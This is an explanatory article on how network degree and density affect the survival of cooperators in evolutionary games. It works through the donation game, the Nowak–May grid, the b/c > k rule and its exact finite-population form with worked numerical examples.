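# Network density and the survival of cooperators in evolutionary games

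## Why do defectors win when everyone interacts with everyone?

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Biologists apply it to animals and microbes that inherit their behaviour, and social scientists apply it to people who copy one another. One of its oldest problems is explaining cooperation, which here means giving something up so that somebody else benefits. Cells, animals and people all do this. Yet in the simplest models, the individuals who give (cooperators) become rarer until only those who take without giving (defectors) remain.

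Those models assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which is rarely true. A person deals mostly with a few relatives, friends and colleagues, and a bacterium with the cells beside it. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the players on a square grid where they played only with their neighbours, and cooperators survived in clusters. Theorists have since studied the game on many kinds of networks, and the case where everyone meets everyone remains the baseline for that work.

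### The donation game

The usual model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains the name with a story about two bank robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

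Game theorists call the payoff for defecting against a cooperator T (temptation), for mutual cooperation R (reward), for mutual defection P (punishment), and for cooperating with a defector S (sucker's payoff). A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that in a repeated game two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

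Much of the mathematics on networks uses a simpler version, the donation game, which needs only two numbers. A cooperator pays a cost c, and the partner gains a benefit b. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing, but still receives what cooperators give. When two players meet, the first earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | −c |
| Defector | b | 0 |

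So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The benefit has to be larger than the cost. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) points out that if the cost exceeded the benefit, two cooperators would earn less than two defectors and there would be no point in cooperating. Most results in the field are thresholds for the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c.

In the donation game, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains exactly c, whether the partner cooperates or defects. In a general Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain against a cooperator (T − R) can differ from the gain against a defector (P − S), so a result for the donation game need not hold for every Prisoner's Dilemma.

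### What makes a game evolutionary

Classical game theory assumes players who reason about what the others will do. In an evolutionary game a player simply has a strategy, perhaps a genetic one, and sticks to it until some event replaces it. Success then changes the mix of strategies. The modeller converts each player's payoff into fitness, usually by the formula

fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff,

where w, the intensity of selection, lies between 0 and 1. Fitter players leave more copies of their strategy. The copies can be offspring or they can be imitators, and the exact procedure by which one player's strategy replaces another's is the update rule.

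None of this requires the players to understand the game, so the same equations can describe bacteria and people. John Maynard Smith, whose 1973 paper with George Price brought the approach into wide use, found it paradoxical that game theory had proved easier to apply to biology than to economics, the field it was designed for.

### Networks, degree and density

In a game on a network, each player occupies a node, and a link joins every two players who play each other. In most models the same links determine who can copy or replace whom, though Nowak noted that in principle the two could have separate networks. A player's degree, k, is the number of partners the player has. A regular graph is a network in which every player has the same degree.

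Network density is the share of all possible links that exist. N players have N(N − 1)/2 possible links, and a regular graph where each player has k links has a density of k/(N − 1). *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) includes a grooming network of 24 Japanese macaques with 103 of 276 possible links, a density of 0.37. The average monkey has 8.6 grooming partners, and the best-connected one has 16.

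Degree and density are easy to confuse. If every player in a population of 20 has ten partners, the network's density is 0.53. In a population of 10,000, the density is only 0.001, although each player still has ten partners. Most theorems in this field concern degree, and researchers who write about "sparse" or "dense" networks very often mean degree.

In a complete graph, everyone is linked to everyone else, so each of the N individuals has degree N − 1 and the density is 1, the maximum. This is the network form of a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet anyone.

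### The sum that cooperators cannot win

Take a complete graph of N players, i of them cooperators. Each cooperator receives b from the i − 1 other cooperators and pays c for each of its N − 1 partners, so it earns b(i − 1) − c(N − 1). Each defector receives b from all i cooperators and pays nothing, so it earns bi. Subtract one from the other and the number of cooperators drops out:

defector's lead = b + c(N − 1).

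With 100 players, b = 5 and c = 1, the lead is 104, whatever the mix:

| Cooperators among 100 players | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 396 | no defectors | 396 |
| 99 | 391 | 495 | 392 |
| 50 | 146 | 250 | 198 |
| 1 | −99 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | no cooperators | 0 | 0 |

The defector's 104-point lead has two parts. Ninety-nine points are costs that the defector does not incur. The other five arise because a cooperator helps everyone else but not itself, so a defector always has one more helper than a cooperator. This second part hardly matters in a large population, but in a population of two it can be the larger part.

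The last column shows why the result is a dilemma. Each additional cooperator raises the average payoff, which is highest when everyone cooperates. But selection depends on individual payoffs, not the average. A lone defector among 99 cooperators earns 495, where everyone earned 396 before. Its strategy spreads, and the average falls from 396 towards 0.

A cooperator could catch up with a defector only by having more cooperating partners. In this example, it gives up 99 in payoff and gains 5 from each cooperating partner, so it would need at least 20 more of them than the defector has. On a complete graph it has one fewer, because everyone interacts with everyone else and a cooperator is not its own partner.

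Having few partners does not by itself change this. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth analyze a large population in which each player meets only z others, drawn at random again each round. In the donation game, a cooperator then earns cz less than a defector on average. The gap shrinks as z falls, but defectors take over for every value of z. Having few partners can help cooperators only if the partnerships last.

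### The same result for an infinite population

Theorists often assume an infinite population, so that chance averages out and a single equation describes the process. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator's expected payoff per encounter is bx − c and a defector's is bx.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) builds the equation in two steps. First, the share of cooperators in the next generation equals their present share multiplied by their fitness and divided by the average fitness. If cooperators are less fit than average, their share shrinks. Second, when the change from one generation to the next is small, a continuous equation can stand in for the generation-by-generation rule. This is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. In its most common form it sets the growth rate of a strategy equal to its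 fitness minus the average fitness. For two strategies that comes to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperator's payoff − defector's payoff),

and in the donation game the bracket is always −c, which leaves

dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x).

The benefit b drops out of the equation because cooperators and defectors receive help equally in an infinite well-mixed population. They differ only in the cost c, which cooperators alone bear. With c = 1, a population that starts with 99% cooperators falls to 50% after about 4.6 units of time and to 1% after about 9.2. A population made up entirely of cooperators stays that way, since the equation does not introduce new strategies, but any fraction of defectors, however small, starts the decline.

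Defectors also win when players imitate those who earn more. Suppose each player occasionally looks at a random other player and, if that player earned more, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule also yields the replicator equation. Some cooperators can survive under other rules. Szabó and Fáth considered players who do not copy anyone but pick whichever strategy currently earns more, with some random error. These errors keep a few cooperators in the population, and more survive as the error increases, up to half when choices are entirely random.

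### Chance in a finite population

Real populations are finite, so luck matters. A single cooperator may die at once or, against the odds, leave descendants who take over the population. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues studied this with a simple process in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. At each step, one individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. Without mutation, the process can end only with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. The fixation probability, ρ, is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy spreads to the whole population.

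Theorists judge whether ρ is high or low by comparing it with its value when strategy has no effect on fitness. In that case, each of the N individuals is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole later population, so ρ = 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator among defectors has a fixation probability above 1/N, and opposes it if the probability is below 1/N. This is a modest standard, since in a population of 100 selection favours a strategy with a 1.1% chance of taking over, even though a single newcomer using it disappears 98.9% of the time.

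The exact formula shows what happens on a complete graph. Write f(i) for a cooperator's fitness and g(i) for a defector's when there are i cooperators. Then

ρ = 1 / (1 + sum),

where the sum has N − 1 terms, and the m-th term is the product of the ratios g(i)/f(i) from i = 1 to i = m. If strategy does not matter, every ratio is 1, the sum is N − 1, and ρ is 1/N as it should be. In the donation game the defector is fitter at every i. Every ratio is therefore above 1, the sum is above N − 1, and ρ is below 1/N. This holds for every population size, provided that selection is not so strong as to make fitness negative. The same argument run in reverse gives a lone defector among cooperators a better chance than 1/N.

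On most other networks the calculation is far harder, because a cluster of cooperators can break up into countless shapes. Theorists get round this by assuming weak selection, which means that w is much smaller than 1 and the game has only a small effect on fitness. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, defended the assumption on the ground that many different factors contribute to an individual's overall fitness and the game is just one of them. It is also a mathematical convenience, and what holds under weak selection may fail when the game decides who lives and who dies. For the complete graph, with payoffs averaged over a player's partners, weak selection gives

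ρ ≈ (1/N) × [1 − w(b + c(N − 1))/2].

The defector's lead from the table appears again inside the bracket. With N = 100, b = 5 and c = 1, the formula becomes 0.01 × (1 − 52w). At w = 0.001, the lone cooperator's chance of taking over is about 0.95%, against 1% for a neutral newcomer. For large networks, Ohtsuki and colleagues' condition for this chance to rise above 1/N is b/c > k.

### Three meanings of "sparser"

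The literature uses words such as "sparse" and "density" for at least three different things. On a square grid where every player has four neighbours, each can cut a player's average number of encounters per round from 4 to 2.4, but the resulting populations are very different.

One way to make a network sparser is to remove 40% of its links at random, which keeps everyone in the network but leaves them with fewer partners on average. Ohtsuki and colleagues meant this by fewer connections. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2026) also defines sparse networks as those with low degree.

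Another way is to empty 40% of the sites, which leaves the remaining players with 2.4 neighbours on average. This lowers population density, the share of sites that players occupy. The population becomes smaller and patchy, and some players have no neighbours. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *If players are sparse social dilemmas are too*, simulated games on grids with vacant sites and found that vacancies can help cooperators, especially near the percolation threshold, the occupancy at which scattered groups of players first join into one connected group. In simulations that Szabó and Fáth reviewed, removing up to about 5% of the sites raised the share of cooperators, apparently because the gaps blocked the spread of defection.

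Finally, all the players and links can stay, with each link used only 60% of the time, so a player meets the same four partners less often. *Temporal Interaction and its Role in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2024) varied the probability of interaction and found that cooperation was highest at intermediate values. When interactions were rare, players' earnings hardly differed, so they had little reason to copy one another.

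A finding about one of these meanings of "sparser" may not apply to the others. Fewer links per player has the most theory behind it, and experimenters have tested it most directly on people. Below, "sparser" means fewer links per player unless stated otherwise.

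## How can fewer neighbours keep cooperators alive?

On a complete graph, a cooperator always has one fewer cooperating partner than a defector. On a sparse network it can have more, when partnerships last and players copy their neighbours. After a player copies a neighbour, the two share a strategy and keep playing each other. A cooperator therefore gains a cooperating partner each time a defecting neighbour copies it, while a defector loses one each time a cooperating neighbour copies it.

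Each such change matters more to a player with few neighbours. It affects a quarter of the help a player can get from four neighbours, but only a hundredth of the help from 100.

### Assortment

Assortment is how much more often cooperators meet cooperators than defectors do. Let p be the share of cooperators among the neighbours of cooperators, and q the share of cooperators among the neighbours of defectors. Then

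assortment = p − q.

In a donation game, a cooperator gives up c to give each partner b. If everyone has k partners, the average cooperator earns k(bp − c) and the average defector earns kbq, where p and q are the average fractions of cooperators among a cooperator's and a defector's partners. Cooperators earn more on average when assortment, p − q, exceeds c/b, which is 0.2 for b = 5 and c = 1. On a complete graph of N players with i cooperators, p is (i − 1)/(N − 1) and q is i/(N − 1), so assortment is always −1/(N − 1), slightly below zero.

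Suppose 100 players form a ring, each playing the two people beside it, and ten of them cooperate. Everything depends on where the ten are:

| b = 5, c = 1 | Ten cooperators in a row | Ten cooperators scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators among cooperators' neighbours (p) | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Cooperators among defectors' neighbours (q) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Assortment | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| Average cooperator earns | 7.0 | −1.1 |
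| Average defector earns | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Local copying can produce such rows and patches from a random start, because each copy appears next to its original. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002) simulated a 40-by-40 grid in which half the players, placed at random, started as cooperators. Each player played against its four nearest neighbours and then copied whoever had earned most. Most cooperators soon disappeared, but the rest survived in a few small clusters, which then grew until cooperators were the majority.

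But a higher average does not guarantee survival, because players compete only with those near them. In the row of ten, the cooperator at each end earns 3, the defector next to it earns 5, and the cooperators inside the row earn 8. If players copy the best earner among themselves and their neighbours, each end cooperator copies the cooperator beside it, and the row survives. If players instead compare themselves with one random neighbour and copy it whenever it earns more, each end cooperator eventually copies the defector. The row then shrinks from both ends until nobody cooperates, even though cooperators earn more on average than defectors as long as at least two cooperators remain. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) likewise found in *More Spatial Games* that the strategy with the higher average payoff can steadily die out.

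### Nowak and May's grid

In the 1992 model, every cell of a square grid holds one player. In each round, each player plays its eight neighbours and itself, and adds up the payoffs. Then all players update at once, each adopting the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Players do not remember earlier rounds, and nothing is random once the starting positions are set.

Two cooperators playing each other earn 1 each. A defector playing a cooperator earns b, which is greater than 1, and all other payoffs are 0. Here b is the temptation payoff, T, not the benefit in the donation game. The grid game is also more favourable to cooperators than a donation game, because they lose nothing when they meet a defector.

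A cooperator's score is the number of cooperators in the 3-by-3 square centred on it, including itself, so its score is at most 9. A defector's score is b times the number of cooperators it touches. We can use these scores to work out when each strategy spreads.

A single defector among cooperators scores 8b. The cooperators beside it score 8, and those one step further away score 9. Each cooperator beside the defector compares 8b with 9 and copies the defector if 8b is larger, which means b > 1.125.

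The defectors now form a 3-by-3 block and earn nothing from one another. The one in the centre scores 0, each one in the middle of a side has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3b, and each one at a corner has five and scores 5b. The block grows only if a corner defector outscores the best cooperators nearby, which requires 5b > 9, or b > 1.8. When b is between 1.6 and 1.8, the block stays as it is. When b is between 1.125 and 1.4, it shrinks to a single defector, which spreads and shrinks back again indefinitely.

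A lone cooperator among defectors disappears in one round. In a 2-by-2 block of cooperators, each member scores 4, while a defector outside the block touches at most two of them and scores at most 2b. If b < 2, the cooperators score more, so all twelve surrounding players copy them and the block becomes 4 by 4. Along a straight front between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator scores 6 and a defector 3b, so cooperators advance under the same condition. Above b = 2 they can no longer advance, but Szabó and Fáth note that a 3-by-3 block of cooperators can survive until b reaches 3. Its central member scores 9 and no defector outside the block scores more than 3b, so the other eight members copy the central one.

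Between 1.8 and 2, then, both strategies can expand. The range depends on the odd rule that players play themselves, which adds one point to every cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, worked out the same conditions without that rule:

| | With self-play | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|
| A lone defector spreads | b > 9/8 | b > 1 |
| A block of defectors grows from its corners | b > 9/5 | b > 8/5 |
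| Cooperators advance along a straight front | b < 2 | b < 5/3 |
| A 2-by-2 block of cooperators grows | b < 2 | b < 3/2 |
| Both strategies can expand | 1.8 to 2 | 1.6 to 1.67 |

Without self-play, the range in which both cooperators and defectors expand is a third as wide, and a block of cooperators must be larger than 2 by 2 to grow in that range. In 1996 Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli argued that self-play makes sense if each cell stands for a population whose members all use the same strategy. If a cell holds a single individual, they thought it more natural to leave self-play out.

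Within this range of b, neither side can eliminate the other. A large square of defectors gains ground at its corners, where 5b exceeds 9, and loses ground along its sides, where 3b is less than 6. Clusters of cooperators grow, collide and break apart, and new ones form. Nowak and May found that the share of cooperators fluctuated around 0.318 from most starting positions. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, rebuilt the model with b = 1.85 and 90% cooperators at the start, and saw the same shifting clusters. In Nowak's version without self-play, the share is about 0.30. At lower values of b in that version, cooperators fill most of the grid and defectors persist in thin lines, while at higher values defectors fill most of it and a few clusters of cooperators stay still. In both cases, the final shares depend strongly on the starting positions.

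### The problem of the shared clock

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that individuals in nature rarely all act at once. They repeated one of Nowak and May's runs, which starts with a single defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators. When all players updated their strategies at the same time, an intricate symmetrical pattern of cooperators and defectors had formed by generation 217. They then let players update one at a time, in random order, and kept everything else the same. Within about a hundred generations, everyone was defecting. The same thing happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

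The scores help to explain the difference. Suppose b = 1.85 and one defector on a straight front switches to cooperation before its neighbours do. The defector beside it now touches four cooperators instead of three and scores 7.4. The best cooperator that the new cooperator touches scores only 7, so the new cooperator switches back at its next turn and the front stalls. At corners, defectors still score 9.25 against 9 and keep advancing. When the whole front moves at once, no cooperator ends up alone in front of the others. In a similar example from EvoLudo, Christoph Hauert's collection of interactive tutorials, defectors cannot break through the straight edge of a broad stripe of cooperators, but they get in when the cooperators expand unevenly and the edge becomes ragged.

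Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May addressed the objection in *More Spatial Games*. They compared deterministic rules with rules that involve chance, simultaneous changes with changes in continuous time, and regular grids with players in random positions. Szabó and Fáth reviewed this work and concluded that spatial models can maintain cooperation even with some randomness, but over a smaller range of b. In their own comparison, with eight neighbours and no self-play, cooperators died out at a lower b when players changed one at a time and with some error. Nowak showed a 3-by-3 cluster of cooperators spreading through a world of defectors at b = 1.59, without self-play and with one player changing at a time.

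If the rules include chance, one strategy must eventually take over, but Nowak points out that this can take longer than the lifetime of the universe, so cooperators and defectors coexist in practice.

In a second chapter, *Robustness and fragility*, Izquierdo and colleagues tested how much the 1992 result depends on its details. Starting from the run at b = 1.85, they made four changes separately: players sometimes choose at random, nobody plays themselves, players change strategy one at a time, or two defectors earn 0.1 each instead of 0. Each change destroyed cooperation, apart from a few small clusters that survived in some runs. With a 5% chance of a random choice, the share of cooperators fell from about 32% to about 3%, and most of those remaining were cooperating because of the random choices. Cooperation also vanishes when only about 15% of players change strategy out of time with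 the rest.

At b = 1.3, by contrast, more than half the players cooperated in the long run when Izquierdo and colleagues made all four changes at once and started with 25% cooperators. The survival of cooperators at a modest temptation is therefore much less fragile than the famous shifting patterns between b = 1.8 and 2.

### Enlarging the neighbourhood

Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli (2004), in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, investigated how far the number of neighbours can rise above eight before the grid behaves like a complete graph. In their game, players choose how much to help. A player who invests I loses 0.7 × I, and the partner gains 8 × (1 − e^(−I)), so the loss rises steadily with the investment while the gain levels off. Two players do best together if each invests about 2.4, which leaves each with 5.6. In a well-mixed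 population, however, investments decline to zero.

Ifti and colleagues put these players on a 70-by-70 grid, where each acted at its own random times. A player played everyone in the square around it, added up the payoffs, and copied the investment of the best earner in that square, occasionally with a small random change. The researchers then widened the square. The last column of the table gives what two players earn from each other if both invest the average amount.

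| Neighbours on each side | Partners | Average investment | Earnings per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.05 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 24 | about 1.05 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.85 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

Cooperation collapses when each player's neighbourhood extends five cells in every direction, which gives each player 120 partners. The threshold stayed the same on larger grids, so it depends on the number of partners (degree) rather than the share of the population they make up (density). On a small grid of 30 by 30, however, random swings were so large that cooperation sometimes died out even when the neighbourhood extended only four cells.

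The figure of 120 is specific to this game, in which a small first investment gives the partner about 11 times what the investor puts in, and players copy the best earner nearby. Both features favour cooperators. Under the condition b/c > k, which assumes weak selection and a different way of copying, the same investment could spread only among players with up to about 11 partners.

Larger neighbourhoods hurt cooperators because a cluster of a given size protects its members less. In the donation game, the player at the centre of a 3-by-3 cluster of cooperators meets only cooperators if everyone has eight partners, and earns 8b − 8c. With 24 partners, that player still gets help from eight but helps all 24, and so earns 8b − 24c. With 120 partners the player earns 8b − 120c, which is positive only if b > 15c, and the cluster would need 121 players instead of nine for its central member to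 meet only cooperators. Ifti and colleagues add that players near the edge of a cluster come into contact with more defectors, whose high earnings tempt them to switch. When the neighbourhood includes the whole grid, clusters give no protection and the result is the same as on a complete graph.

Cooperation also requires players to copy roughly the same people they play with. Ifti and colleagues let the neighbourhoods for playing and copying differ in width, including fractional widths, where a player meets those in the outermost ring only some of the time. Investment collapsed once the widths differed by more than about 0.5, regardless of which was larger. If players copy from further away than they play, cooperators see successful defectors they would otherwise not notice. If they play further away than they copy, they help too many defectors. The researchers then gave each player two random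 widths between one and four, and let successful players pass these on along with their investment. The two widths converged, and cooperation persisted.

Nowak describes a related test with players at random points on a plane, where two players are neighbours if they are closer than a certain radius. Cooperators survive only up to some radius.

Ifti and colleagues also compared two kinds of network that are not grids. In a random network, every pair of players has the same chance of a link. In their social network, people introduce their acquaintances to one another, so two partners of the same player are often partners too. This property is called clustering. It describes the links, whereas a cluster of cooperators is a group of neighbours with the same strategy. With 6,000 players, cooperation disappeared at a density of about 0.003 in the random network and 0.025 in the social one, or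 an average of about 20 and 150 partners per player. These averages hardly changed with the size of the network, so the critical density falls as the population grows.

Ifti and colleagues concluded that clustering is what allows cooperation to develop and persist. Clustering should help because, when a cooperator's partners are also each other's partners, a group of cooperators keeps more of its help inside the group and has fewer links through which defectors can exploit it. But the two networks differ in other ways. In the social network, some players have far more partners than others, and such inequality also raised the share of cooperators in simulations that Szabó and Fáth reviewed. The comparison cannot separate the two effects, so it remains unclear how much of the gap between 20 and 150 partners comes from clustering.

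## How many neighbours are too many?

In a donation game on a large network where every player has k partners, selection favours cooperation if b/c > k. When the benefit of help is five times its cost, the condition holds with four partners but not with six. Ohtsuki and colleagues derived this rule in 2006, assuming weak selection and death-birth updating, which is one particular way of replacing players.

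### Two competitors for one place

Under death-birth updating, a random player dies at each step and one of its neighbours fills the empty place with a copy of itself. Each neighbour's chance of doing so is proportional to its fitness. The same procedure can describe people who occasionally reconsider their strategy and adopt a neighbour's, with some preference for neighbours who are doing well.

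In an example from Ohtsuki and colleagues, four cooperators and four defectors surround an empty place. The cooperators' total fitness is 4(1 − w) + w(10b − 16c), and the defectors' is 4(1 − w) + 3wb. With b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.01, the totals are 4.30 and 4.11, so a cooperator has a 51.1% chance of filling the place. Under weak selection every contest is nearly even, and the question is which strategy has the slight advantage.

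To find the bias, take one cooperator and one defector who both border the empty place. Both received the same help, or none, from the player who died, so that part cancels out. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. With p and q again standing for the share of cooperators among the neighbours of cooperators and of defectors,

cooperator's payoff = b(k − 1)p − ck,

defector's payoff = b(k − 1)q.

The cooperator gives up some payoff to help each of its k partners, so it needs more cooperating neighbours than the defector has. Pair approximation gives the size of this difference by tracking how often each kind of neighbouring pair occurs and ignoring larger patterns.

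Count the links that join two cooperators. Suppose a defector dies and a cooperator's copy takes its place. The new cooperator certainly has one cooperating neighbour, its parent, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q. On average the population gains 1 + (k − 1)q links between cooperators. Now suppose a cooperator dies and a defector's copy takes its place. One neighbour, the parent, is certainly a defector, and each of the others cooperates with probability p, so the population loses (k − 1)p such links. Under weak selection the two events are almost equally common. Gains and losses therefore balance when

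(k − 1)p − (k − 1)q = 1.

On average, the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector among the k − 1 that count, and the extra one comes from the parent. If everyone has four partners and 10% of players cooperate, a cooperator has an average of 1.2 cooperators among its three other neighbours and a defector has 0.2. If half the players cooperate, the averages are 2 and 1. The gap is always one because, under weak selection, the pairs adjust much faster than the overall share of cooperators changes.

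One extra cooperating neighbour is worth b, and helping all k neighbours costs ck. The cooperator's lead is therefore b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k.

The last step is to get from single contests to the whole population. Ohtsuki and colleagues treated the share of cooperators as a random walk with a slight drift. For the donation game their result simplifies to

ρ ≈ (1/N) × [1 + w(N − 1)(b − ck)/2].

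When b/c exceeds k, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population of defectors is above 1/N, and a lone defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators is below 1/N.

### The ring

The random-walk calculation fails at k = 2, where its drift and variance are both zero. On a ring, however, an exact calculation is possible because the descendants of one cooperator always form a single unbroken row.

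Suppose the row has at least three cooperators. Its length can change only when an end cooperator or the defector next to it dies. If the defector dies, the end cooperator, who earns b − 2c, competes for the empty place with another defector, who earns nothing. If the end cooperator dies, the cooperator behind it, who earns 2b − 2c, competes with the defector, who earns b. In both cases the cooperator earns b − 2c more than the defector, so the row tends to grow if b/c > 2.

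When players compared themselves directly with a neighbour, the row shrank because the end cooperator earned less than the defector beside it. Under death-birth updating, these two never compete because they have no neighbour in common. The end cooperator competes with a defector two places away, who gets no help from it and earns nothing.

### Testing the rule

Pair approximation assumes an infinite population, the same degree for everyone, and no triangles of mutual neighbours (Wang, Li and Szolnoki 2026, *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*). Most networks violate at least one of these assumptions, so Ohtsuki and colleagues compared the rule with simulations on rings, grids, random networks with equal degrees, random networks with unequal degrees, and scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many links. The populations had 100 or 500 players, with average degrees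 from 2 to 10. Every run began with one cooperator in a random position and ended when all players had the same strategy.

Ohtsuki and colleagues ran each setting a million times because they were looking for small departures from a chance of 1% or 0.2%. The b/c ratio at which cooperators began to beat those odds was close to k, but usually somewhat above it. The gap was smaller with 500 players than with 100, and widest on the networks with unequal degrees and an average of ten links. The researchers concluded that b/c > k is necessary but not sufficient for selection to favour cooperation in a finite population.

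Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, later proved without pair approximation that if b/c is above k, selection favours cooperation on every large enough regular graph of degree k, with or without triangles. This holds for any initial number of cooperators, provided their positions are random.

### The exact threshold in a finite population

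In 2007 Taylor, Day and Wild, in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, had already worked out how much a limited population size raises the threshold. The critical ratio is

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

Taylor and colleagues derived the formula for the critical benefit-to-cost ratio for very symmetrical networks, in which any two players could swap places without changing the pattern of links. Chen extended it to all regular graphs. With three partners each, the critical ratio is 3.4 in a population of 36 and 6 in a population of ten. Taylor and colleagues also simulated populations of 6 to 20 players with three partners each, 10,000 times per setting, and the formula accurately predicted when cooperators would do better than chance.

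The table gives the critical ratio for 100 players and for 10,000.

| Partners per player (k) | Network density with 100 players | Critical ratio with 100 players | Critical ratio with 10,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 12.25 | 10.02 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 196 | 40.3 |
| 50 | 0.51 | no ratio suffices | 50.5 |
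| 99 | 1 | −99 | 101 |

Among 10,000 players, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is almost exactly k, the number of neighbours each player has. Among 100 players, the ratio rises further above k as k increases. It is 33 with 20 neighbours and 196 with 40. With 50 neighbours, half the population, the formula's denominator is zero and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

Degree and density therefore both matter, in different ways. For all but very small populations the formula is close to

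(b/c)* ≈ k/(1 − 2 × density).

On a sparse network, the denominator in the formula for the required benefit-to-cost ratio is near 1, so the ratio depends almost entirely on the number of partners. At a density of 0.4 the denominator is 0.2, which makes the required ratio five times as large. At a density of about one half, selection cannot favour cooperation, even if each individual has few partners. In a group of ten, for example, five partners each are too many.

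### Meeting times

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) derives a more general formula that covers networks of any shape and explains why cooperation fails when each player's neighbours make up half the population. The derivation follows strategies backwards in time. Each player got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so a player's line of ancestors moves over the network like a random walk. Two players have the same strategy if their lines meet at a common ancestor who lived after the first cooperator appeared.

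The meeting time of two players is the average number of steps before random walks starting from each of them meet, when at each step one of the two walks, picked at random, moves to a random neighbour. The average meeting time is t₁ for two neighbours, t₂ for two players at the ends of a random two-step walk, and t₃ for two players at the ends of a random three-step walk. Allen and colleagues proved that the meeting time equals the expected time the two players spend with different strategies before one strategy takes over.

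Let T be the expected length of the whole contest. A cooperator pays c throughout and has a cooperating neighbour for a time T − t₁. Its competitors under death-birth updating are two steps away. Such a competitor cooperates, and pays c, for a time T − t₂, and its own neighbours, three steps from the first cooperator, help it for a time T − t₃. Selection favours cooperation if

−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃).

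T cancels out, and the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

On a regular graph, two walkers spend equal time in each of their N × N joint positions in the long run. They stand in the same place in N of these positions, so they meet every N steps on average. One step takes them from the same place to neighbouring places, which leaves an average of N − 1 steps until they meet again. Hence t₁ = N − 1.

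Now move one of two walkers who stand at the ends of a random walk, which makes that walk one step longer. If they were apart, they have one step less to wait. If they were together, they become neighbours and have N − 1 steps to wait instead of none. So each time increases by N times the chance that the walkers were together, minus 1. A one-step walk never ends where it began, and a two-step walk does so with probability 1/k. This gives the values that Meng and Masuda (2022) list in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks*:

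t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2, t₃ = N + N/k − 3.

The difference t₃ − t₁ is N/k − 2, and dividing t₂ by it gives the exact formula for the critical ratio on regular graphs. With 100 players and four partners each, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are 99, 98 and 122, so the critical ratio is 98/23, or about 4.26.

In a large population, the rule depends on the probability that a two-step walk returns to its start, which is 1/k. This is the chance that, if a player picks one of its partners at random and that partner does the same, the partner picks the player back. Allen and colleagues found that cooperation does best where such choices are often mutual, including in networks with links of unequal strength.

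Adding links generally makes it harder for selection to favour cooperation on irregular networks too. Allen and colleagues computed the critical ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. Selection could favour cooperation on 71% of them, and on each of these the critical ratio was higher than the average degree. The critical ratio rose with the average degree until no ratio was enough, although it could differ widely between networks with the same average degree. Meng and Masuda changed one link at a time and found that removing a link usually lowered the critical ratio, while adding one tended to raise it.

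### When selection favours harm

With 100 players and 50 neighbours each, t₃ and t₁ are both 99, so a cooperator's neighbours are no more likely to cooperate than its competitors' neighbours. The benefit b therefore cancels out of the payoff comparison, as it does in an infinite well-mixed population, and only the cost remains.

With more than 50 partners, t₃ is smaller than t₁, so cooperators' help benefits their competitors more than themselves. The critical ratio becomes negative. Since the cost c is positive, b has to be negative to reach it. A player then bears the cost c to harm its partners, which biologists call spite. On the complete graph of 100 players, selection favours spite if the harm to each partner is more than 99c.

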